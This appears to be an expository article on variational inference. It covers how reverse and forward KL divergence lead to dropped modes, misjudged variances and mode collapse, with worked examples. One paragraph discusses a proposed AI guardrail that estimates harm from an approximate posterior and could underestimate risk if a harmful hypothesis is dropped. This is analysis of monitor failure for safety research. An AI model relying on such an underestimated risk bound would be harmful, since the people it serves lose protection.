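# Mode-Seeking and Mass-Covering Errors in Variational Posterior Approximations

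## Bayesian posteriors and the two directions of KL divergence

Bayesian inference uses data to revise beliefs about something unknown, such as a physical constant, the weights of a neural network or a choice among rival theories. The result is a probability distribution, the posterior, which gives a weight to each possibility. For most models of interest, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution, chosen by optimization. The kind of error this introduces depends heavily on the quantity being minimized. The usual choice is one direction of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which tends to give fits that leave out possibilities the data support. The other direction tends to give fits that include possibilities the data have nearly ruled out.

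### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Write $\theta$ for the unknown and $x$ for the data. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the weight each value of $\theta$ has before the data arrive. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, give an example from astronomy: someone who assumes that sources spread evenly through space has a prior over distance $d$ proportional to $d^2$. The likelihood $p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the data if $\theta$ were true. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

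$$p(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\int p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)\,d\theta .$$

A coin is either fair, with prior probability 0.9, or biased to land heads 80% of the time, with prior probability 0.1. Ten tosses give eight heads. The prior times the likelihood is 0.00088 for the fair coin and 0.00067 for the biased one. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43.

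That sum is $p(x)$, the normalizing constant, also called the evidence. Here it has two terms, but it can quickly become too long to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of a mixture of Gaussians, where each of $n$ observations comes from one of $K$ clusters, and both the cluster centres and the assignments are unknown. The evidence is then a sum over every way of assigning observations to clusters. Each term is easy to compute, but there are $K^n$ of them, or about $5\times10^{47}$ for three clusters and a hundred observations.

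The numerator of Bayes' theorem, prior times likelihood, is easy to compute for any single $\theta$, so one can calculate how much more probable one hypothesis is than another. The missing quantity is the numerator's total over all $\theta$. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the older way around this problem, uses the numerator to steer a random walk whose long-run visits follow the posterior. According to Blei and colleagues, MCMC is exact in the limit of a long run, while variational inference has no such guarantee but tends to be faster.

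### The approximate posterior

From here on, $p$ on its own means the exact posterior $p(\theta\mid x)$, which is the target of the approximation. The optimizer chooses the approximate posterior $q$ from a set of distributions called the variational family, such as the set of all Gaussians. A richer family can come closer to $p$ but is harder to search.

The commonest family is the mean-field approximation, which treats all the variables as independent:

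$$q(\theta)=q_1(\theta_1)\,q_2(\theta_2)\cdots q_m(\theta_m).$$

*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2025) traces the mean-field idea to physical models of ferromagnetism. The approximation is appealing because its number of parameters grows only linearly with the number of variables. A Gaussian over a thousand variables needs 500,500 numbers for its variances and covariances, while the mean-field version needs a thousand variances. However, $q$ cannot represent correlations between variables, though it can represent any distribution for each variable alone.

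The discussion so far assumes that $q$ is optimized afresh for each dataset. Amortized inference instead trains one network, the inference network, to output $q$ for any dataset or query, so a single training run serves all later uses. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the two approaches for a Gaussian mean-field $q$. The ordinary method optimizes a separate mean and variance for every observation, while the amortized method learns functions that predict them. The predictions may be worse than the separately optimized values, and that loss is called the amortization gap. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, found models where no inference function closes the gap, however expressive. In another case, a fairly large network that took in only the current observation failed to close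 it, but a small network that also took in the previous observation succeeded.

### Two ways to measure the misfit

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it comes in two directions:

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid x)}\right],\qquad \text{forward KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{q(\theta)}\right].$$

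$\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over draws from $q$, and $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average over draws from $p$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Both directions are nonnegative, and each is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The two directions generally have different values.

The most important difference between the two directions is that reverse KL averages over $q$ and forward KL averages over $p$. A hypothesis that $q$ never produces therefore adds nothing to the reverse KL, even if it has substantial weight under $p$, while the forward KL ignores any hypothesis with no weight under $p$, however often $q$ produces it. Margossian and colleagues report that reverse KL is by far the most popular choice in practice. The reason is largely computational.

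Substitute Bayes' theorem into the reverse KL. Since $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $\theta$, it comes out of the average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\theta)+\log p(x\mid\theta)]+\log p(x).$$

The intractable quantity is now a constant that no choice of $q$ can alter. Flip the sign of the other terms and they become the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

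$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\theta)+\log p(x\mid\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\theta)],\qquad \log p(x)=\mathrm{ELBO}(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The KL term is never negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. Raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by exactly the same amount. We can estimate the ELBO by drawing samples of $\theta$ from $q$, evaluating the prior, the likelihood and $q$ at each sample, and averaging. Blei and colleagues also write the ELBO as the expected log-likelihood minus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\theta))$. The first term rewards $q$ for explaining the data, and the second penalizes it for moving away from the prior.

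The ELBO can rank two candidate fits, but because $\log p(x)$ is unknown, it doesn't measure how far the better one is from $p$. A final ELBO of −1,000 is compatible with a gap of either 0.02 or 20 nats.

Forward KL splits up just as easily:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(\theta\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(\theta)].$$

The first term, including the normalizing constant, does not involve $q$, so the optimizer can ignore it. The second term is an average over draws from the posterior, which are what the approximation was meant to provide. Dax and colleagues note that forward KL is workable when one can sample from the target, and reverse KL when one can evaluate the target up to a constant. When both are possible, they usually prefer forward KL because the optimization is more stable. For a single intractable posterior, therefore, one cannot minimize forward KL directly, although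 simulated data offer an indirect route.

### Forward KL with a Gaussian

If $q$ is Gaussian, the forward KL has an explicit solution. In one dimension, with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the part that depends on $q$ is

$$-\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(\theta)]=\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\theta)+(\mathbb{E}_p[\theta]-m)^2}{2v}.$$

The mean appears only in the squared term, which vanishes at $m=\mathbb{E}_p[\theta]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero then gives $v=\mathrm{Var}_p(\theta)$. So the best Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the target, which is called "moment matching".

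The University of Edinburgh course notes *Variational objectives and KL Divergence* prove the general version. Suppose $q(\theta)=\exp(\eta^\top\phi(\theta))/Z(\eta)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of statistics, $\eta$ holds the adjustable parameters and $Z$ normalizes. The gradient of the forward KL with respect to $\eta$ is $\mathbb{E}_q[\phi(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_p[\phi(\theta)]$, which is zero when the two averages agree. For a multivariate Gaussian, $\phi$ contains each variable and each product of two variables, so the mean and the full covariance matrix match.

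The fit depends only on the mean and covariance of $p$. Two posteriors that share them get the same Gaussian, even if one has a single peak and the other has two peaks with no probability mass between them.

### What it costs to drop a hypothesis, or to invent one

Suppose $q$ approximates a posterior $p$ over a discrete set of hypotheses by dropping some of them, with total weight $e$ under $p$, and rescaling the weights of the rest to sum to one. Then $q=p/(1-e)$ on the hypotheses it keeps. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, which is $-\log(1-e)$. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$. It is infinite because $p$ gives weight to the dropped hypotheses, where $q=0$.

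Now let $q$ scale $p$ by $1-e$ and put the remaining weight $e$ on a hypothesis that has no weight under $p$. Wherever $p$ has weight, $p/q$ equals $1/(1-e)$, so this time the forward KL is $-\log(1-e)$. The reverse KL is infinite because $q$ puts weight where $p$ has none.

| Error in $q$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Drops true weight $e$, rescales the rest | $-\log(1-e)$ | infinite |
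| Adds weight $e$ where $p$ has none | infinite | $-\log(1-e)$ |

For $e=0.02$ the finite entries are only 0.020 nats. The reverse KL is also 0.020 nats for a Gaussian $q$ with the right variance and a mean one fifth of a standard deviation off, so by this measure, dropping a hypothesis with 2% of the posterior weight is about as bad as slightly misplacing the mean. Dropping half of the posterior gives only 0.69 nats. The missing hypothesis's predictions make no difference, since only its weight enters the formula.

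*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that approximates a Bayesian posterior, with a guardrail that withholds an output when its predicted harm is too high. If the lost 2% belonged to the theory under which the output does serious harm, the guardrail uses a risk estimate that is too low, and so does any upper bound on the probability of harm that relies on the same posterior.

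*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves the mode-dropping half of the rule for mixtures whose components do not overlap. A fit that reproduces one component of weight $\pi$ and ignores the others has a reverse KL of exactly $-\log\pi$. If it reproduces that component imperfectly, the reverse KL to that component is added. The best fit is therefore not always to the heaviest component. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the lighter one is the better choice whenever the variational family fits it better by more than 0.41 nats.

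Infinite penalties are rare in practice, because real distributions rarely reach zero. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a simulation with a Gaussian target and a $q$ whose centre was already 0.3 standard deviations off. Adding an invented mode of weight 0.05, six standard deviations out, raised the forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 nats and the reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. Moving the invented mode further away left the increase in forward KL at about 0.05 nats, while the increase in reverse KL grew with the square of the distance. The penalty for nearly dropping a hypothesis is also finite. If $q$ gives a 2% hypothesis a weight of one in a million, the forward KL is 0.18 nats; at one in a trillion it is 0.45. Forward KL penalizes a near-total omission far more than reverse KL does, but the penalty grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks.

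### Zero-forcing and zero-avoiding

The standard account of these tendencies is Minka's (2005) Microsoft Research technical report, *Divergence measures and message passing*. Minka places both KL divergences on a single scale, the α-divergences, with reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1. Divergences with α ≤ 0 are zero-forcing, meaning that $q$ must be zero wherever $p$ is zero. Those with α ≥ 1 are inclusive, meaning that $q$ must be positive wherever $p$ is positive. Minka calls this second property "zero avoiding" in the slides for a talk with the same title as the report.

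For α below 1, excluding a hypothesis of weight $e$ adds $e/(1-\alpha)$ to the divergence. At α = 0 this is $e$, slightly less than $-\log(1-e)$, because Minka lets the total weight of $q$ fall below one instead of rescaling it. As α approaches 1, the added divergence grows without limit, which gives the infinite entry in the table.

Most of the literature now calls reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) credits "mass-covering" to Minka and "mode-seeking" to a 2006 textbook by Christopher Bishop, though Minka's report already uses the phrase "mode-seeking property". The labels describe how $q$ relates to a given target, and they can mislead when the target itself changes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty,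 the target is often already concentrated on one solution, so a model can lose diversity by matching it correctly.

Minka's smallest example shows both tendencies in four cells. A binary variable $x$ equals 1 with probability 3/4, and a second variable $y$ always equals $x$. The joint distribution therefore has weight 1/4 on (0,0), 3/4 on (1,1) and nothing on the two mismatched pairs. Fit a mean-field $q$, which has to treat $x$ and $y$ as independent:

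- Forward KL gives each variable its correct probabilities. The joint weights come out as 1/16 and 9/16 on the true pairs and 3/16 on each impossible pair, so 37.5% of $q$ sits on combinations that never occur.
- Reverse KL puts everything on (1,1), at a cost of $-\log(3/4)$, or 0.29 nats. The pair (0,0), a quarter of the truth, is gone.

No mean-field $q$ can cover both possible pairs without also putting mass on the impossible ones, and any mass there makes the reverse KL infinite. Minka points out that, as a result, adding $y$ to the model moves the mean-field estimate of $x$ from 75% to certainty, even though $y$ carries no information about $x$.

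### When the direction makes no difference

Both divergences are zero only at $q=p$, so $p$ is the unique minimizer of both whenever the variational family contains it. In the last example, the two answers would coincide if $q$ could be any distribution over the four cells. Minka says that if the family fits the target well, any of the divergences will do, and the choice should depend on how much computation each requires. But in most applications, as Margossian and colleagues say, the family does not contain $p$.

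Even when the variational family contains $p$, the optimizer may not find it. When Blei and colleagues ran a standard mean-field algorithm on a Gaussian mixture from ten random starting points, it reached ten different ELBO values. Reverse KL also has what Dax and colleagues describe as an exploration problem. The training samples come from $q$, so a region that $q$ does not already reach supplies almost no samples, and nothing draws the fit towards it. A flexible network can therefore miss a mode even if some setting of its weights would represent $p$ perfectly.

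Forward KL averages over samples from $p$, which avoids that problem, but a finite sample can miss a hypothesis entirely. A hypothesis with weight 0.02 is absent from 100 independent posterior draws about 13% of the time. The training loss then has no term for it, so it does not include the infinite penalty that the exact average gives for leaving the hypothesis out.

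## Misjudged variance on a single correlated peak

An approximation can include all the important hypotheses and still misjudge their uncertainty. This happens even when the posterior is a single Gaussian peak, if its variables are correlated and $q$ treats them as independent.

Someone measures the temperatures of two rooms, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with one badly calibrated thermometer. The unknown calibration error has variance 0.9 and shifts both readings by the same amount. Each reading also has an independent error of its own, with variance 0.1. If the prior over the temperatures is nearly flat, the posterior is a Gaussian with covariance matrix

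$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each temperature has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The determinant of $\Sigma$, a measure of how much area the distribution covers, is $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

### Fitting an independent Gaussian

Let $q$ be a Gaussian that treats the temperatures as independent, with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. Both directions of KL give $q$ the correct mean, so only the variances are in question. With equal means, the reverse KL is

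$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\left[\frac{v_1+v_2}{0.19}-\log v_1-\log v_2+\log 0.19-2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each variance to zero gives $1/v_i=1/0.19$, so $v_1=v_2=0.19$. Forward KL again matches moments. An independent Gaussian has no covariance to adjust, so it matches only the two means and variances, which gives $v_1=v_2=1$.

The value 0.19 is the variance that $\theta_1$ would have if $\theta_2$ were known exactly. A wide independent $q$ would often produce pairs of temperatures that are far apart. Reverse KL penalizes those pairs heavily because they are very improbable under $p$, and an independent $q$ can only avoid them by shrinking in every direction. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, find the same shrinkage in a time series where each value is $\lambda$ times the previous one plus noise. If $q$ treats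 two successive values as independent, it gives each a fraction $1-\lambda^2$ of its true variance, which is 19% at $\lambda=0.9$ and about 0.2% at $\lambda=0.999$. Slowly changing series like these are common.

The determinant of the reverse-KL fit is $0.19^2=0.036$, against a true value of 0.19, and the forward-KL fit has a determinant of 1. So one fit covers too little area and the other too much. But the picture changes for combinations of the two temperatures. The variance of a sum is $\Sigma_{11}+\Sigma_{22}+2\Sigma_{12}$, and for a difference the last term changes sign:

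| | True value | Reverse-KL fit | Forward-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each temperature | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Determinant | 0.19 | 0.036 | 1 |
| Variance of the sum | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |

The reverse-KL fit gives the sum a tenth of its true variance and the difference 1.9 times its true variance. Estimates of the average temperature based on this fit will therefore be overconfident, and judgments about which room is warmer will be underconfident. The forward-KL fit, though known as mass-covering, also understates the variance of the sum, by almost half.

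No choice of $v_1$ and $v_2$ matches the variances of both the sum and the difference under $p$, because under an independent $q$ both have variance $v_1+v_2$. The error comes from the choice of variables, since the sum and the difference are independent under $p$ and a mean-field approximation in those variables would be exact.

### A small divergence with large errors in every variance

The KL divergence is a poor guide to the size of these errors. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, study $n$ variables in which every pair has the same correlation $\varepsilon$. Reverse KL then multiplies each true variance by

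$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,(1+(n-1)\varepsilon)}{1+(n-2)\varepsilon},$$

which is 0.19 for two variables with correlation 0.9 and approaches $1-\varepsilon$, here 0.1, as $n$ grows. They also prove that, for a Gaussian target, the reverse KL of the best fit equals the shortfall in entropy. (The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its determinant, plus a constant.)

The entropy shortfall is 0.83 nats for the two temperatures. It is only 2.9 nats, or 0.029 per variable, for a hundred variables with the same pairwise correlation, although $q$ now gives every variable about a tenth of its true variance. Shrinking the variances lowers the entropy of $q$, but ignoring the correlations raises it by nearly as much. Margossian and Saul show that the net loss per variable goes to zero as the number of variables $n$ grows. The approximation is therefore good for a physicist who wants the entropy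 of a large system, but bad for a statistician who wants an error bar on one parameter.

### The impossibility theorem

Margossian and colleagues turn this conflict into a theorem. They consider three measures of uncertainty:

- the marginal variances $\Sigma_{ii}$, which describe each variable alone;
- the marginal precisions $(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}$, the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix;
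- the generalized variance, which is the determinant of $\Sigma$.

If the variables of $p$ are correlated, a factorized $q$ can match at most one of the three. The theorem does not require $p$ or $q$ to be Gaussian, and it holds for every factorized $q$, so a better objective cannot remove this limit.

The proof takes the measures in pairs. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a covariance matrix is smaller than the product of its diagonal entries unless the matrix is diagonal. If a factorized $q$ has the correct variances, the determinant of its covariance matrix equals that product and is therefore too large (1 instead of 0.19 for the temperatures). The same inequality applied to $\Sigma^{-1}$ shows that if $q$ has the correct precisions, the determinant of its covariance matrix is too small (0.036 instead of 0.19).

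The remaining pair is variances and precisions. In a Gaussian, the reciprocal of a variable's precision is its variance given all the other variables. The total variance is this conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional mean. For $\theta_1$ that is $1=0.19+0.81$, where 0.81 is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing $\theta_2$. An independent $q$ has no such second part, so it cannot have both the right variance and the right precision. (The same inequality between the entries of $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$ holds for any covariance matrix, which is why the theorem isn't limited to Gaussians.)

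For a Gaussian target, reverse KL matches the precisions, while forward KL matches the variances. Margossian and Saul trace the reverse KL result to Turner and Sahani's *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (2011).

### The ordering of divergences

Margossian and colleagues prove that as α rises from 0 to 1, the variances fitted by minimizing the α-divergence rise steadily from the reverse-KL values to the forward-KL values, so the determinant is correct at exactly one α in between. For two variables of equal variance, such as the temperatures, this α is 0.5. In general, it depends on the number of variables and their correlations, which one would already have to know to choose α.

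The ordering also covers score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of $\log q$ and $\log p$ instead of their values. They come in a reverse and a forward version, with averages over $q$ and $p$ respectively. For a correlated Gaussian target and an independent Gaussian $q$, the objectives always fall in the same order, from smallest fitted variances to largest. For the temperatures the variances are:

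| Objective | Fitted variance (true value 1) | Determinant (true value 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse score-based | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 1 |
| Forward score-based | 1.81 | 3.28 |

The reverse score-based divergence can be more overconfident than reverse KL. With three or more strongly correlated variables, it can shrink a fitted variance to zero, and the forward version can make one infinite. The KL and α-divergences always give finite, positive variances here.

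The proof covers only Gaussian targets, so Margossian and colleagues also fitted independent Gaussians to seven non-Gaussian ones. The predicted order of the marginal variances held for a heavy-tailed distribution, a crescent-shaped one and a logistic regression on credit data. A skewed distribution showed slight violations, possibly from noise in the optimization. The order failed for models of test preparation in eight schools, household radon levels and changing volatility in a time series. The first two models are hierarchical, and their funnel-shaped posteriors are far from Gaussian.

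Ordering the fits by entropy worked better, with no clear failure on any target. However, the comparison included fewer divergences for the larger models, because the α-divergences were too noisy to optimize beyond ten dimensions. The researchers had no reliable way to minimize the forward score-based divergence at all. They also couldn't compare the fitted entropies with the true ones, so the experiments support the order of the estimates but don't show which estimate is closest to the true entropy.

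### Overestimated predictive variance

The example of the two temperatures shows that reverse KL can overstate the variance of a combination of variables. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler et al., 2026) shows that in linear regression, the combinations whose variance it overstates tend to be the ones that matter for prediction.

The model predicts an output $y=\theta^\top x$ plus Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. The coefficients in $\theta$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the model is correctly specified. The exact posterior is then Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the noise-free prediction at input $x$ has variance $x^\top\Sigma x$. The mean-field fit has the same mean but a diagonal covariance matrix $S$, so its noise-free prediction differs only in the variance,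 which is $x^\top S x$.

Data reduce the uncertainty most along the direction in which the training inputs vary most, so the exact posterior is narrowest there. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance in that direction is never smaller than the exact variance. They also prove that the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the exact posterior's principal axes average exactly 1, so a fit that is overconfident along one axis must be underconfident along another. For the temperatures, the axes are the sum and the difference, with ratios of 0.1 and 1.9.

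Their main theorem concerns the average over the $N$ training inputs. Let $\Gamma$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over those inputs. The exact posterior satisfies $\Sigma^{-1}=N\Gamma/\sigma^2+I/\tau^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any covariance matrix $A$, the average predictive variance is therefore

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma A)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}A)-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(A)}{\tau^2}\right],$$

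where tr adds up the diagonal entries. The first trace on the right equals the number of coefficients both for $A=\Sigma$ and for $A=S$, because the fit matches the precisions. Only the last term differs, and subtracting gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma S)-\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma\Sigma)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N\tau^2}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)-\mathrm{tr}(S)\right].$$

The bracket on the right is the total variance the fit has lost on the coefficients, and it is never negative. So the more overconfident the fit is about the coefficients, the more underconfident it is, on average, about predictions at inputs like the training data. If test inputs come equally from all directions, the fit is overconfident about predictions on average, which agrees with the usual account.

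The effect can be extreme with many coefficients. Suppose the prior variance is 1, every training input lies on the line where all coordinates are equal, and the data reduce the variance along that line to 0.01. Each mean-field variance is the harmonic mean of the exact variances along the principal axes. With two coefficients, it is 0.02. With 1,024 coefficients, 1,023 of the axes still have the prior variance, and the mean-field variance is 0.91, so the fit is almost as uncertain as the prior even at the training inputs. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance approaches the prior variance as the number of coefficients grows. In their simulations with 1,024 coefficients, a single best estimate with no uncertainty predicted far better than the mean-field fit.

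This offers one explanation for the "cold posterior effect", the observation that Bayesian neural networks often predict better with an artificially sharpened posterior. Sharpening to a temperature $T$ below 1 multiplies the mean-field variances in this model by $T$. In the example with two correlated temperatures, $T=0.53$ corrects the variance of their difference but cuts the variance of their sum to 0.2, when the true value is 3.8. On real regression datasets with 500 basis functions, Odgers and colleagues found that $T$ below 1 best matched the exact predictions for training inputs and for test inputs like them. Test inputs unlike the training data needed a higher $T$, often above 1.

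The evidence for neural networks is much more limited. It comes from two networks, with layers of 16 and 512 units, trained on the same simple curve. The 512-unit network had much wider uncertainty bands where there were data, as the theory predicts, but there was no exact posterior to compare against.

### When reverse KL underestimates uncertainty

The claim that "reverse KL underestimates uncertainty" is true for an independent Gaussian fitted to a correlated Gaussian, if uncertainty means the entropy or the variances of the individual variables. (A variable uncorrelated with all the others keeps its correct variance.) The claim is false for the precisions, which the fit matches, and for any combination of variables that the data constrain much more tightly than the variables themselves. It is also false if $q$ can have a full covariance matrix, because the best fit to a Gaussian target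 is then the target itself.

When the target is not Gaussian, a fit that ignores correlations tends to underestimate variance, but not always. Margossian and Saul fitted independent Gaussians to five Bayesian models and a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians. The ratio of true to fitted variance, averaged over the variables, was above 1 for all six. But in one version of the eight-schools model, the fit overestimated the variance of some individual variables. The mixture had by far the largest shortfall because the fit collapsed onto one mode. Even the entropy can be overestimated. Margossian and Saul cite Turner and Sahani, who demonstrated this with a mixture of heavily overlapping Gaussians in one dimension, where there are no correlations to ignore.

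## How reverse and forward KL fit two separated peaks

A posterior can have two separated peaks when two quite different explanations account for the data. A single Gaussian cannot match such a posterior. Take one unknown $\theta$ with

$$p(\theta)=0.7\,\mathcal N(-5,1)+0.3\,\mathcal N(5,1),$$

where $\mathcal N(\mu,v)$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The approximate posterior $q$ is one Gaussian with adjustable mean and variance.

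### One Gaussian, two peaks

The peaks are ten standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. The reverse KL is $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36 nats, if $q$ matches the heavier peak, and $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20 nats, if it matches the lighter one. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both would put much of its mass in the gap, where $p$ is close to zero. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance as $p$ has a reverse KL of 3.7 nats. The best fit is therefore $\mathcal N(-5,1)$, which leaves out the 30% of the posterior in the lighter peak.

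A fit centered on the lighter peak is a local minimum of the reverse KL, so an optimizer that starts near +5 will usually stay there. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the same pair of minima for two equal peaks. Restarting from several points and keeping the fit with the highest ELBO would find the heavier peak here, since its ELBO is 0.85 nats higher, but that fit would still miss the 30% of the probability mass in the lighter peak.

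When $q$ fits one peak, the reverse KL doesn't depend on that peak's height. If the lighter peak had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be more than four times as tall as the heavier one, but $q$ could narrow to match it and the reverse KL would still be 1.20 nats. Minka makes this point about a tall, narrow Gaussian next to a short, wide one. The single most probable value of $\theta$, however, would be in the taller peak.

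Forward KL again gives $q$ the mean and variance of $p$. Stephenson and Broderick, in *Understanding Covariance Estimates in Expectation Propagation*, write these out for a mixture with weights $\pi_k$, means $\mu_k$ and variances $v_k$:

$$m=\sum_k\pi_k\mu_k,\qquad v=\sum_k\pi_k\left[v_k+(\mu_k-m)^2\right].$$

Here $m=-2$ and $v=0.7(1+9)+0.3(1+49)=22$. The forward KL of this fit is 0.93 nats, against 14.4 for a $q$ that matches only the heavier peak. But the density of $q$ is highest at −2, three standard deviations from the nearest peak of $p$. The density of $q$ is 27 times that of $p$ at −2 and about 52,000 times at 0. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, predictions made from such implausible parameters are unlikely to be sensible. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) uses the label "mean-seeking", which is more accurate than "mass-covering"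 for a Gaussian $q$.

| | Exact posterior | Reverse-KL fit | Forward-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2 | −5 | −2 |
| Variance | 22 | 1 | 22 |
| Probability that $\theta>0$ | 0.30 | 0.0000003 | 0.33 |
| Probability that $-3<\theta<3$ | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.44 |

If positive values of $\theta$ are dangerous, the forward-KL fit gives nearly the right probability of danger, while the reverse-KL fit is useless. If values between −3 and 3 are dangerous, the forward-KL fit overstates their probability about twentyfold. Moving the peaks to ±10 would raise the forward-KL variance to 85, while the reverse-KL fit would stay as narrow as before, with the same reverse KL divergence of 0.36 nats.

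Under forward KL, a heavy-tailed $q$ can fit better when centred on one peak than when centred midway between the two. Stephenson and Broderick consider a symmetric posterior with two equal peaks and a symmetric $q$ of fixed shape. If $\log q$ is concave, as for a Gaussian, centring $q$ midway does at least as well as centring it on a peak. If $\log q is convex, the ordering reverses, and the log of a heavy-tailed density is convex in its tails. For two equal unit-variance peaks at ±5, the forward KL of a Cauchy distribution with scale 1 is 0.65 nats lower when it is centred on one peak than when it is centred midway.

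### Peaks that differ in two variables

In the example, $q$ collapses onto one peak because it must be Gaussian. A one-dimensional $q$ that could take any shape would equal $p$. The factors of a mean-field approximation can take any shape, but that helps only if the peaks differ in a single variable.

In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) found that the mean-field fit recovered both peaks in one test, with unit-variance peaks at (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 0), but collapsed onto one in another, with peaks at (−8, −8) and (8, 8).

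A small calculation shows where the change happens. Let two equal peaks with unit variances be far apart in $\theta_1$ and a distance $D$ apart in $\theta_2$. Suppose $q$ puts a share $a$ of its $\theta_1$ distribution at the first peak and the rest at the second. Because $q$ treats the variables as independent, it has to use the same $\theta_2$ distribution for both. The best choice is a unit-variance Gaussian somewhere between the two, and the reverse KL becomes

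$$\log 2+a\log a+(1-a)\log(1-a)+\frac{D^2}{2}\,a(1-a).$$

The first three terms measure the error in the shares, which is zero at $a=1/2$. The last term is the penalty for misplacing $\theta_2$, and it is zero only if $q$ puts no mass on one of the peaks. Up to $D=2$, the minimum is at equal shares. Above that there are two minima, and the smaller share falls quickly, to 6% at $D=2.5$, 1.2% at $D=3$ and 0.03% at $D=4$. Sheng and colleagues compare the collapse to the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, whose mean-field approximation has one solution at high temperature and two at low temperature.

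When $p$ has two widely separated peaks on the diagonal, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the independent $q$ that minimizes forward KL puts weights of 0.49 and 0.09 on the peaks and the remaining 0.42 on combinations that have almost no probability under $p$. It also exaggerates the ratio between the peaks, which becomes 5.4 to 1 instead of 2.3 to 1. Minka notes the same distortion in the four-cell example, where the ratio is 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

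### Why an independent $q$ cannot keep both

Sheng and colleagues generalize this by writing the target as $p=w\,p_0+(1-w)\,p_1$, where the components $p_0$ and $p_1$ can have any shape. They define separation using two coordinates, $\theta_j$ and $\theta_k$, with a threshold on each. The thresholds divide space into four corners: low–low, high–high and two mixed ones. The components are $\varepsilon$-separated if $p_0$ has at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its probability in the low–low corner and $p_1$ has at least $1-\varepsilon$ in the high–high corner. Either coordinate may have its sign flipped, so the definition also covers peaks on the other diagonal. They call the components "well-separated" if $\varepsilon=0$.

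Their Lemma 2.2 deals with well-separated components. Its wording is slightly different, but the argument that its consequences need is this:

1. The mixed corners have no probability under $p$. If $q$ has any there, the reverse KL is infinite.
2. Suppose $q$ has some probability in both the low–low and the high–high corner.
3. Then $\theta_j$ must be high with positive probability under $q$, and $\theta_k$ must be low with positive probability.
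4. Since $q$ treats the two as independent, the probability that $\theta_j$ is high while $\theta_k$ is low is the product of those two numbers, which is positive.
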